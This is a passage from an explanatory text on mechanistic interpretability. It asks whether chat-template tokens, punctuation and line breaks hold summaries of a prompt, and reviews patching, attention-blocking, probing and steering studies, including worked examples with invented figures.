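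Leaks between positions are harder to spot. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined what certain attention heads obtained from the relation words in a factual sentence, such as "is owned by". When it blocked all but the last of those words from reading the subject, the correct answer's average rank among the tokens that the heads promoted from the relation words fell from 1,278 to 1,446. Some information about the subject had evidently moved into the relation words. Similarly, if the reply in a chat prompt is blocked from reading the content tokens, it can still read whatever the markers have copied from them. If it is blocked from reading the end-of-turn token, it can still read whatever that token has passed to the markers after it.

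The researchers in the example run several blocks, each in all layers. For each block, they score the word after "Apollo 11:" for both prompts and measure the gap between the two scores. General damage should affect both prompts in much the same way, whereas the gap falls to zero only if the model has lost the difference in language. The share kept is the gap under a block divided by the original gap of 6. Here, "reply tokens" are the words of the fixed opening, and the five markers run from the end-of-turn token to the last prompt token.

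| Blocked links (invented results) | French prompt | German prompt | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | −2.0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| Reply tokens cannot read content tokens | 3.2 | −1.6 | 4.8 | 0.80 |
| Reply tokens cannot read the five markers | 2.8 | −1.4 | 4.2 | 0.70 |
| No later token can read the end-of-turn token | 3.7 | −1.7 | 5.4 | 0.90 |
| Reply tokens can read the end-of-turn token but no content tokens or other markers after it | 2.7 | −1.2 | 3.9 | 0.65 |
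| Reply tokens cannot read content tokens or any of the five markers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

With the content tokens blocked, the reply keeps 80 per cent of the language difference, which must come from the markers. With the markers blocked, it keeps 70 per cent, which comes directly from the message. The shares sum to more than one because the model has the same information in both places. The end-of-turn token alone can supply 65 per cent, which supports the use claim. But the reply keeps 90 per cent when no later token can read the end-of-turn token, so the dependence claim fails for language. The last row is a check on the code, since the only earlier tokens the reply can still read are identical for both prompts.

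If the researchers had run only the fourth of these tests, they might have concluded that the end-of-turn token was irrelevant. A token can appear unimportant when another token holds the same information. For example, if the line break after the end-of-turn token had independently copied the language from the message, blocking either token alone might do nothing, while blocking both removed most of the effect. Researchers therefore need to block the two tokens separately and together.

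Models can also compensate for an intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", attention heads that take over a task when researchers disable the heads that normally do it. In one study they cite, the backup heads replaced about 0.7 of the lost effect, which left 0.3 visible. A small loss after blocking a route may therefore mean that the model normally relies on that route but can use another. By the definition used here, that would still count against dependence, because the other route suffices.

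A large loss also needs a control, because blocking any heavily used links can disrupt a model. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies how a model chooses between named options, each with a marker token. The paper blocks the markers from reading their own option's description and, in separate runs, blocks other kinds of links in the same layers, including those from the markers to the question and to the other options. A comparable control for the end-of-turn token would block the reply from reading another template token, such as the one that opens the user's message. That token comes before the user's words, so it can't contain anything about them, and blocking it should leave the gap intact.

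### A label or a summary

The example so far involves only a choice between two languages, which takes one bit of information. A summary of a prompt would have to include much more, such as the topic, the desired length and any facts the reply needs. Suppose the researchers patch the end-of-turn token from "Describe Apollo 11 in French" into "Describe volcanoes in German". If the model then writes about volcanoes in French, later tokens have taken only the language from the end-of-turn token. A reply about Apollo 11 in French would be better evidence of a summary.

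Testing for one property at a time misses whatever the researchers didn't think to test. KL divergence compares the model's whole next-token distribution in two runs. For distributions *P* and *Q* it is

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}
$$

where *x* ranges over all possible next tokens. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With just two possible words, if *P* gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and *Q* gives 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.37 using natural logarithms. In the other direction it is 0.51, so researchers need to state which run is the reference.

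Zhang and Nanda measure a patch's effect as the reduction in divergence from the clean run. Dividing this by the original divergence gives a share comparable to recovery:

$$
1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{corrupted}})}
$$

Blocking allows a similar calculation without conflicting prompts. The researchers take a normal reply and calculate the next-token distribution at each word after the first. They do this with full access to the prompt, with access only to the end-of-turn token, and with no access to the message or any marker after it. Suppose the average divergence from the full-access run is 2.0 with no access and 1.7 with the end-of-turn token alone. The token then restores only 15 per cent of what the message contributes to the reply, which would fit a language label much better than a summary, even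 though the token accounted for 65 per cent of the language difference.

Unlike a narrow score, KL divergence registers every change, including trivial differences in phrasing, but it doesn't show which property caused them. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) generally recommends logit differences because they exclude effects that researchers don't want to measure, while Heimersheim and Nanda recommend comparing several measures. To test for a summary, researchers can use logit differences to measure named properties and KL divergence to measure how much of the reply those properties leave unexplained.

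Simple counts are less useful because they can miss partial effects. If the patched score in the Apollo example had been −0.5, recovery would have been 0.25, but the model would still have ranked the German word higher, so a count of French answers would have shown no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out a related problem with probabilities, which is that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

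### The same tests on the base model

Testing the origin claim requires running these tests on the base model from which the chat model was fine-tuned. Suppose the base model, given the same two conversations, scores 1.5 for French and −0.5 for German. With the French end-of-turn activation patched into the German prompt, it scores 0.1. Recovery is then 0.6 divided by 2, or 0.3, compared with 0.75 in the chat model. That would suggest that the base model already stored the language at this token to some degree and that fine-tuning strengthened this.

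Recovery becomes unreliable when the base model barely follows the instruction. If its two scores were 0.2 and 0.0, a random change of 0.1 would give a recovery of 0.5. Researchers should report the scores themselves and choose properties that also affect the base model's output. Language and topic are better choices than refusal, which a base model may rarely produce.

A base model may have rarely or never seen the end-of-turn token in training, so it might store less there than the chat model only because the token is unfamiliar. Running both models on a plain-text version of the conversation, with a blank line after the user's message, would help test this. If the chat model also stores more at the blank line, fine-tuning has probably strengthened storage at the ends of messages in general. If it stores more only at the end-of-turn token, the base model's unfamiliarity with that token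 could still explain the difference.

In *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, Nanda (2025) recommends comparing base and chat models as a research area. His suggestions include measuring the KL divergence between the two models at each token, and patching activations or swapping weights between them to find where the important changes are. The list doesn't mention end-of-turn tokens or summaries of the prompt. An experiment on Gemma 2 applies the patching idea to template tokens by swapping their activations between the base and chat models.

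### What different results would mean

The table applies the four claims to some possible results for one property, assuming the relevant controls worked. "Later words" are reply words after the first, scored so that the reply itself doesn't give the property away.

| Result | Presence | Use | Dependence | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe finds the property at the end-of-turn token, but patching has no effect in either direction, alone or with the other markers | For | Against | Against | Open |
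| A linear probe fails, but patching the end-of-turn token changes later words | For | For | Open | Open |
| Patching the end-of-turn token changes later words, but the property survives when no later token can read it | For | For | Against | Open |
| Patching the end-of-turn token changes later words, and the property disappears when no later token can read it | For | For | For | Open |
| Patching all five markers changes later words, but patching the end-of-turn token alone does not | Open | Open | Open | Open |
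| Patching all five markers changes only the first word | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Patching the end-of-turn token works equally well in the base and chat models | For | For | Open | Against |
| Patching the end-of-turn token works much better in the chat model, including with a plain-text format | For | For | Open | For |

Patching all five markers together can produce a large effect without settling any claim about the end-of-turn token. The effect might come entirely from the other four markers, or the end-of-turn token might hold one of several copies of the summary, too weak to change the reply on its own. Patching each marker separately, and then every marker except the end-of-turn token, would help distinguish these cases.

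## Commas and full stops as summary positions in pretrained models

The idea that language models gather information at tokens with little meaning of their own comes from research on commas. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) examined how the GPT-2 and Pythia families of base models represent whether a text is positive or negative. The models took this information directly from words such as "horrible", but they also collected it at commas, full stops and certain nouns, and used it from there. The team named this the "summarization motif". Base models have no conversation format, so these experiments involve no template tokens, but a full stop, like an end-of-turn token, comes after all the words it might summarise.

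### Sentiment at commas

The team first needed a way to locate sentiment in an activation. They wrote short film reviews from a template, each with one adjective and one verb that were either both positive or both negative, and recorded the activation at the adjective. They then looked for the direction that best separated the two groups. The simplest of their five methods subtracts one average from the other:

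$$
u=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}a_x-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}a_x
$$

Here *P* and *N* are the positive and negative reviews, and *a* is the activation at the adjective. Another method, distributed alignment search, tunes a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as much as possible. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five methods gave similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means the same direction). A random direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them.

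The main test used Pythia-2.8b and real one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The researchers added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and checked whether the model favoured "positive" or "negative". They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent, while chance was 50 per cent. They then removed information from the activations in every layer.

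| What they removed | Where | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Every token | Under 1% | Over 99% |
| Sentiment direction | Every token | 71% | 62% |
| Sentiment direction | Commas only | 18% | 82% |
| Whole activation, replaced by the average comma | Commas only | 17% | 81% |

Removing sentiment everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 points, and removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18, so the paper attributes nearly half of the effect to commas. The logit difference gives a smaller share, about a quarter, because it fell by 71 per cent in the first case and 18 per cent in the second. The quarter is probably the better estimate of how much sentiment passes through the commas, because accuracy changes only when an answer flips, and a small loss of signal can flip many close cases. Both measures show that the model uses the commas,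 but it still classifies most reviews correctly without the sentiment stored there.

The last row of the table helps distinguish a sentiment label from a fuller summary. Replacing the whole activation at each comma did about as much damage as removing only the sentiment direction, so the commas contributed little besides sentiment on this task. They may have held much more information, but the task couldn't have revealed it because the model only had to choose between "positive" and "negative".

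A second experiment with Pythia-2.8b compared commas with the words before them. Each prompt described two people's feelings about parties, invited both people to a gala, and ended by naming one of them, as in "John feels very". The model had to choose between "excited" and "nervous". The researchers patched in information from a story with the opposite preferences, and held the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't shift its attention to other tokens. Patching a whole phrase such as "John hates parties", including its comma, reduced the logit difference by 75 per cent. Patching only the words reduced it by 38 per cent, and patching only the commas reduced it by almost as much, 37 per cent. This is evidence that the model used information at the commas, but not that it depended on them, because it might have done better without them if it could have redirected its attention.

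The relative effects of patching the punctuation and patching the phrases before it changed when the prompts got longer. In a version with full stops instead of commas, the team inserted irrelevant text about hats and bicycles after each preference, then compared the effect of patching the full stops with that of patching the phrases before them.

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops relative to phrases |
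|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

A phrase and its full stop are adjacent, so the extra text moves both away from the end of the prompt, and closeness to the answer can't explain the change. If the trend continued, summary positions would matter more in long chat prompts than in these short stories. That is a large extrapolation from 22 tokens, and Tigges and colleagues call the result a first step.

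None of this shows why the sentiment is at the comma. After "The acting is superb," a base model has to predict whether the next word is "and" or "but", and sentiment helps with that. The model could be computing sentiment at the comma for this prediction, with later tokens also using it, which Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs. The chat template fixes the token that follows an end-of-turn token, so the model doesn't have this reason to collect sentiment there.

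In these models, a summary can evidently form in stages at several tokens, not only at punctuation. In GPT-2 small, the researchers traced the film-review task to nine attention heads, some of which wrote sentiment to the word "movie" near the end of the prompt. In Pythia-2.8b, heads that read the commas passed the information on to the repeated name and to "feels".

### Full stops in three fine-tuned models

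Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, that the role of punctuation differs greatly between models. They used short logic puzzles from the RuleTaker dataset. In one puzzle, Harry is tall, tall people are round, and the question is whether Harry is round. The model has to answer "True", "False" or "Unknown".

The team tested GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma 2 2B. All three did badly on the puzzles at first, so the team fine-tuned them on the puzzles. The results therefore come from models trained for a narrow task rather than from plain base models or chat models.

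In one set of experiments, the researchers set activations to zero after a single layer and let the remaining layers run as usual. They called punctuation "sufficient" in a layer if accuracy stayed high when they zeroed every token except the full stops and question mark. They called it "necessary" if accuracy collapsed when they zeroed only the full stops and question mark. In another set, they replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from a different puzzle and counted how often the model gave the answer that fitted the other puzzle.

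| | GPT-2 small | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 27% | 44% | 45% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Weights trained | All | Small added set | Small added set |
| Layers where punctuation is sufficient | 7 to 11 | First and last | 12, 15 and 17 |
| Layers where it is both sufficient and necessary | 5 of 12 | 1 of 24 | None |
| Success of swapping the first full stop | Peaks in layer 4 | About 60% in layer 4, about 20% in others | Negligible |

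Much of the apparently strong GPT-2 result comes from the question mark. In the last five layers, accuracy was high when only the question mark was kept and collapsed when only the question mark was zeroed. The question follows the puzzle, so the question mark comes last in the prompt. If the model produces its answer from that position, the late layers there must hold the answer whether or not the model stored a summary. The same problem applies to the last prompt token in a chat model.

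The full stops come earlier, so they are a better test, but zeroing them gives confusing results. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the question mark alone was enough to solve the puzzles, so the full stops can't have held anything indispensable. Yet zeroing only the full stops in that layer made accuracy low. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other words "dilute" the question mark. To check, they kept the question mark, zeroed the full stops and restored different proportions of the remaining tokens, from one in 15 to four in five. Accuracy fell as they restored more of the original information, which suggests that zeroing disturbs the computation in ways that have little to do with where information is stored. Gemma's pattern is also hard to explain as storage, since punctuation was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17 but not in the layers between them.

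Swapping replaces activations with those from another puzzle instead of setting them to zero. Suppose the original puzzle begins "Dave is nice." and the replacement begins "Ben is purple." After swapping the activations, the researchers ask "Is Ben purple?" The original text never mentions Ben, so "True" would mean that the swapped activations contained the fact. Some of the study's questions checked only that the model no longer had the original fact, with "Unknown" as the expected answer. Those are weaker evidence, because a damaged activation could produce the same answer.

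In all three models, swapping the words of the first sentence worked well in early layers and much less well later. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, this drop coincided with the peak effect of swapping the full stop. Chauhan and colleagues interpret this as information moving from the sentence to its full stop during the first four layers. Swapping the words after that has less effect because later tokens can get the fact from the full stop. The effect of swapping the full stop then fades too, possibly because the information has moved again. In Gemma, swapping the words also became less effective, but swapping the full stop never had an effect, so the information must have taken another route.

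The reason for the difference is unclear. The paper suggests that models with short context windows compress more, and says GPT-2 has the shortest window, followed by DeepSeek and then Gemma. But its table lists 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 16,000 for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma, so Gemma's window is shorter than DeepSeek's. The paper also mentions that Gemma learnt partly by imitating a larger model. Fine-tuning is another possible cause. The researchers trained all of GPT-2's weights on the puzzles, but for the other two they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. GPT-2 therefore had more freedom to start storing facts at full stops.

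Gemma solved the puzzles as well as GPT-2 did, with no detectable use of the first full stop, so findings about end-of-turn tokens in one model may not hold for others.

### How much one full stop can hold

Sentiment is a single label, and a RuleTaker fact is only a few words long. The best evidence on how much one token can hold comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether entire sentences can be recovered from the activation at the final full stop.

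They used seven models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia-12b, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B, Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-20b. GPT-2 XL and Pythia are base models, and GPT-OSS is a chat model. Developers released the other four as both base and chat models, and the names in the paper could refer to either.

For each model, the researchers took the full stop's activation at five depths, from the first layer to the last. They trained a separate six-layer transformer to reconstruct the preceding text from that one vector, with no other input from the language model. A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word was right and in the right order.

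| Text before the full stop | Example | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | The spy helped the poet | 100% in every model and layer tested |
| List of three to five nouns | lion, trouble, kindness, pepper, rubber | Typically above 85% |
| Complex sentence | The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer | Typically above 50% |

The lists contained five different nouns from a vocabulary of 300, so there are about 2.3 trillion possible lists. Identifying one takes about 41 bits if all are equally likely, compared with one bit for a label that distinguishes French from German. A powerful decoder can learn what typical sentences look like, but it can't guess five arbitrary nouns, so the information must be in the activation.

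The experiment doesn't show how this would scale to a user's message. The longest lists had five nouns, and exact recovery was already much less reliable for sentences of a dozen words. The last token of a message of several hundred words may hold only rough information about it. But a better decoder might recover more than 41 bits, and longer texts, because the activations contained between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers, depending on the model.

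McCoy and colleagues also worked out how the words are arranged in the vector. They approximated each activation *E* with a formula that pairs every word with its position:

$$
E\approx W\left(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\right)+b
$$

Here *f* is a vector for a word, *r* is a vector for its position, and ⊗ combines the two by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. *W* and *b* are a learnt matrix and offset that convert the total into the model's format. The most successful version counted each position from both ends, so in a list of three, the middle noun is second from the left and second from the right. For complex sentences, this worked much better than describing each word by its grammatical role. The full stop seems to hold something closer to a record of the words in order than to an analysis of the sentence.

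The decoder was more accurate on complex sentences when given these approximations instead of the real activations. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it recovered 96 per cent of sentences from the approximations and 71 per cent from the real activations. The paper concludes that the real activations follow the formula imperfectly and that the approximation removes some of the noise.

The formula also makes it possible to edit one word without touching the others. To replace an old word with a new one in the same position, the researchers subtract one term and add another:

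$$
E'=E-W(f_{\text{old}}\otimes r)+W(f_{\text{new}}\otimes r)
$$

They replaced one noun in lists of five and in sentences made of two simple clauses joined by "and". In all seven models, the decoder produced the intended text almost as often as it had recovered the original from an unedited activation. The words are therefore separable within the vector, at least for a decoder trained to read it.

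The language model itself never had to read the edited full stop, so this is evidence that the information is present there, but not that the model uses it. McCoy and colleagues recognise this limit, and tested GPT-OSS's own answers in further experiments on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, with prompts in its normal conversation format. They edited the activations of many input tokens across all layers, and 31 types of edit produced the intended answer in 90.3 per cent of cases on average. These edits show that the model uses the structure that the formula describes, but not that it reads a summary from any single token.

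One comparison is evidence against a summary. When McCoy and colleagues changed which word occupied a position, editing only that word's activations worked almost as well as editing every token thought to contain a trace of it. Editing the word alone worked much less well when they moved a word to a different position. They conclude that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at the word itself and spreads information about structure over more tokens. This assumes that later tokens didn't pick up the new word through attention. If the conclusion is right, a full stop may contain a nearly complete copy of a sentence that the model has little need to use.

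The decoding results show that full stops in GPT-2 XL and Pythia hold whole sentences, so models can store text this way without fine-tuning for chat. Recovering a user's message from an end-of-turn token would therefore not show that fine-tuning had put it there. It might not even show anything specific to that token, because the full stop or question mark just before it could hold the same information.

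### The function-token hypothesis

In *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* (2025), Zhang, Lin and Li of ByteDance offer a general account of why common, nearly meaningless tokens might gather information. They define function tokens as the most frequent tokens that together make up 40 per cent of all occurrences in a large sample of web text. Only 122 tokens meet this definition, including the full stop, the comma, the line break and "the".

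Their hypothesis has two parts. When a model is running, function tokens reactivate whatever in the earlier text best predicts what comes next. During pretraining, the word after a function token is hard to predict, which pushes the model to learn new features, meaning directions in its activations that correspond to recognisable concepts.

In the first test, the researchers counted the features linked to each token in Gemma 2 9B, a base model. They ran about 5 million tokens of text through it and split the activations into roughly a million possible features with a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a combination of a few learnt directions. They linked a token to a feature if the feature was ever active at that token. In layer 20, the full stop alone was linked to 51 per cent of the features that appeared, and the ten most frequent tokens together to 76 per cent.

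Frequency could produce much of this by itself. A token that appears in every document has many chances to coincide with any given feature, and one coincidence is enough for a link. A fairer comparison would use the same number of occurrences for every token. But frequency doesn't explain why the full stop's share rose from 23 per cent in layer 9 to 51 per cent in layer 20, then fell to 37 per cent in layer 31, since the full stop was equally common in all three. The rise fits the idea that the full stop takes in context by the middle of the model, although the percentages aren't strictly comparable because each layer had its own set of features.

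The second test used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and was more relevant to the question about template tokens. When a prompt asked for the capital of Russia in Chinese, features for "Speak Chinese" and "Russia" were active at the corresponding words and at later function tokens, including a line break. The researchers then steered the model only at the template's final line break. Activating the "Speak Chinese" feature there made the model answer "Where is Mount Fuji?" in Chinese. Activating the "Russia" feature made it answer a request for a university with Moscow State University.

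That line break is the last prompt token, so steering there could have changed the first word of the reply directly, with the rest of the answer following from it. The experiment shows that these features can control a reply from the last prompt token, but not that the model had stored a summary there. It also didn't test the end-of-turn token separately, and it used a few selected prompts and features.

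Zhang and colleagues tested the pretraining half of the hypothesis by training two models from scratch and measuring their loss on four kinds of prediction. The figures below are for the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Current token | Next token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Content | 4.27 |
| Content | Content | 3.08 |
| Function | Function | 1.87 |
| Content | Function | 1.64 |

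In this table, "content" means any token outside the 122. Content tokens that followed function tokens were the hardest to predict. Almost anything may follow a full stop, so the model has to use much of the earlier text to narrow down the options, whereas it needs little context to predict the second half of a long word. Pretraining therefore puts pressure on the model to collect information at full stops. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers didn't train a comparison model without this pressure to see whether it collected less information there.

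The same reasoning leads to a different expectation for end-of-turn tokens. These barely occur in web text, so they don't meet the paper's definition of a function token, though they are very common in fine-tuning data. More importantly, the template makes the token after them easy to predict. The last prompt token is more like a full stop, because the model has to predict the first word of the reply there, which is hard. If difficult predictions cause information to collect at a token, the summary should form at the last prompt token, and a summary in the end-of-turn token would need another explanation. Zhang and colleagues leave open how post-training changes what happens at function tokens.

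## Line and paragraph breaks: information that is present but not always used

Rhyming couplets are a good test of whether a model uses information stored at a token with little meaning of its own. The last word of the first line determines how the second line must end, and the model writes that ending several words later. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models prompts such as "A rhyming couplet: She felt a sudden sense of fright," with a line break at the end. A suitable second line is "and hoped that dawn would end the night." To choose the final word, the model can get the rhyme by attending to "fright" directly or, if it has stored the rhyme at the line break, by attending to the line break.

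The study covers 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui don't say whether these were base or chat models. Qwen3 32B must have been fine-tuned, because it has no openly available base version, as Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) note in *What's the plan?*, another study of rhyming. The other 13 could be base or chat models.

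The prompts were plain text without template tokens. The model starts writing immediately after the line break, so the line break is more like the last prompt token than the end-of-turn token.

### A summary or a plan

A summary is information about text the model has already read, such as the "-ight" sound at the end of the first line, while a plan is about text it has yet to write, such as the choice of "night" as the final word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) looks for plans inside Qwen3 models and counts an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a specific future word or concept and also shapes the words leading up to it. By this standard, a model that writes most of the second line without regard to the rhyme and then picks a word to rhyme with "fright" has no plan.

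At a line break, information about the first line is hard to separate from a plan for the second, because a model's output depends on the preceding text. Anything at the break that identifies the first line will help to predict the second, even if the model hasn't yet computed anything about the second line.

### The rhyme is present in all three families

Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They then trained linear probes to predict the model's final word from the activation at a single position after a single layer. They trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on 200, counting both exact matches and guesses that rhymed.

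In the largest model of each family, probes were much more accurate at the last word of the first line and at the line break than at the opening words of the second line. The models therefore didn't carry the rhyme forward equally at every position, even though those opening words can also attend to "fright". The difference in accuracy between the line break and the first word after it generally grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest.

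On ordinary text, the same kind of probe did no better than guessing from overall word frequencies when it predicted eight tokens ahead, the average distance from the line break to the final word of a couplet. The couplet form evidently makes the final word more predictable, but that doesn't require the model to have planned the word. A probe that detects only the "-ight" sound can guess "night" or "light" and often be right.

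### Only one model uses it at the line break

To test whether the model uses this information, Ma and Rui patched activations between prompts with different rhymes. For example, they ran the "fright" prompt with an activation from an otherwise identical prompt whose first line ended in "fear". Both prompts included the start of the second line, "and hoped that", so the patch had to affect a later word. After one successful patch at the last word of the first line, the model completed the second line as "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

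For each of five pairs of prompts, the model finished the line 20 times, and the researchers counted how often the line rhymed with the word from the other prompt. The table shows the results of patching one position in every layer at once.

| Model | Other rhyme after patching the last word | Other rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
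| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7 per cent at the line break. In Gemma 3 27B, both patches work because information about the rhyme passes from the last word to the line break. Patching "fright" therefore changes the rhyme information at the line break too.

#### The shift around layer 30

Patching one layer at a time shows where in Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers this happens. Patching the last word works well in early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break has little effect until about the same layer, and its effect peaks at 63 per cent in layer 33.

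Before the shift, patching the line break doesn't change the rhyme, because the line break doesn't contain the rhyme information yet and later gets it from the original "fright". After the shift, the line break has its own copy, so patching the last word no longer changes the rhyme. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. They found none in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B, where patching the line break had almost no effect in any layer.

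The peak is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48 to 78 per cent, and individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. A steering experiment with ten rhyme sounds and far more prompts gave the same pattern. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break produced the intended rhyme in 85 to 95 per cent of cases between layers 30 and 40. It almost never did so in the other two models.

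Damage is unlikely to explain the patching effect. When Ma and Rui replaced activations with zeros or with activations from a sentence about the weather, the model produced few of the target rhymes, although they report these controls only for the last word. The storage in Gemma 3 27B also seems specific to the line break. The comma after "fright" is a separate token, and patching it had almost no effect, even though it can also attend to "fright".

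#### The five attention heads

Some attention heads must carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching any single head's output at the line break had no measurable effect, so Ma and Rui looked for heads that might work together. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word. The top three gave the last word between 95 and 99 per cent of their attention. Patching those three together had almost no effect, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of cases.

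A stricter version of the test, called two-stage path patching, isolates the route through these heads:

1. The researchers run the "fright" prompt with only the last word's activation replaced by the one for "fear", and save what each chosen head writes to the line break.
2. They run the original "fright" prompt again and insert only those saved outputs at the line break.

With the top five heads, which are in layers 28 and 30, this changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of cases. Replacing the line break's entire activation at the best layer had changed it in 63 per cent, so the five heads recover about 90 per cent of that effect:

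$$
\frac{57}{63}\approx 0.90
$$

This share is uncertain because its confidence interval extends past 100 per cent and because patching more heads reduced the effect, to 47 per cent with ten heads and 32 per cent with 15. But patching randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did patching the feed-forward networks at the line break. These results support the claim that a few attention heads produce most of the effect.

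### Why the probes were misleading

Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B encode the rhyme at the line break, probably because attention at that position picks up information from "fright". But later tokens did not have to get the rhyme from there, since they could still attend to "fright" itself. Probes alone would have wrongly suggested that these models also get the rhyme from the line break.

Probe results improved with model size in all three families, but larger models did not always use the line break more. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model made almost no use of it, while a Gemma model less than half its size did use it.

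The patching results are also limited, because a patched line break conflicts with the original word. Qwen3 and Llama 3 follow the word, but they might be able to use the line break if they couldn't attend to the word. Counting rhymes could also have missed partial effects.

#### Use without dependence

Attention blocking avoids the conflict. Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma 3 27B's attention to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model still rhymed well with either one blocked, but not with both. It therefore uses the line break but doesn't depend on it, because the last word is enough. The block presumably applied only to the second line, since the line break must still have been able to attend to the last word to supply the rhyme.

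Maar and colleagues steered 23 models, including both base and chat versions of every model except Qwen3 32B. Steering at the last word worked in all of them, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Fine-tuning therefore evidently didn't create the storage at the line break, although the chat versions generally rhymed more often.

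The researchers also studied how the chat version of Gemma 2 9B retrieves the rhyme at later words. When they steered at the line break, two attention heads carried most of the effect to the second line. In four examples, copying only those two heads' outputs from the steered run reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the change in the model's preferred wording. Both heads attend to the last word of the first line as well as to the line break, which may explain why steering at the line break was somewhat less effective than steering at that word.

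### From a stored rhyme to a planned line

Ma and Rui measured only how the second line ended. Their patching results show that Gemma 3 27B uses rhyme information stored at the line break, but this information could be only a summary of how the first line sounded. To tell whether it is also a plan for the second line, researchers have to check whether it affects the words before the rhyme.

In Maar and colleagues' experiments, steering a model towards a different rhyme also changed earlier words in the line. Gemma 2 9B continued a first line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The lines differ from the third word onwards, and "bathed in a golden" leads up to "light".

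To measure this across many couplets, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. If the rest of the line leads up to a particular rhyme, the model should often choose that rhyme even without seeing the first line. The model chose the new rhyme for steered lines about as often as it chose the original rhyme for ordinary lines. In Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break gave results comparable to steering at the first line's last word.

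This is evidence of planning for a sound, but not necessarily for a particular word. Maar and colleagues describe an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) that comes closer to showing a planned word. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found a representation of "rabbit" at the line break. When they suppressed it, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Both words rhyme with "grab it", so a summary of the sound couldn't have determined which one Claude used. The evidence comes from a few examples, and other researchers can't repeat the experiment because the model is closed.

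A model can also rhyme without planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the same line to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The internal features that favoured "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the paper describes this as improvisation. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found little planning when Qwen3 models completed couplets, although the 8-billion-parameter models matched at least the vowel sound in over 70 per cent of cases.

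Maar and colleagues, by contrast, report some planning in all 23 of their models, including the Qwen3 ones. The disagreement may be partly about definitions. Their tests count any tendency for earlier words to lead towards the right rhyme as planning. Hanna and Ameisen's definition is stricter, requiring an internal representation that both causes a specific word or concept and prepares for it.

### Moving one activation into another text

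In the couplet experiments, the first line stays in the prompt, so the model always has another source for the rhyme. In a transplant, researchers remove that source by copying the activation at one token into an unrelated text, then look at what the model writes there.

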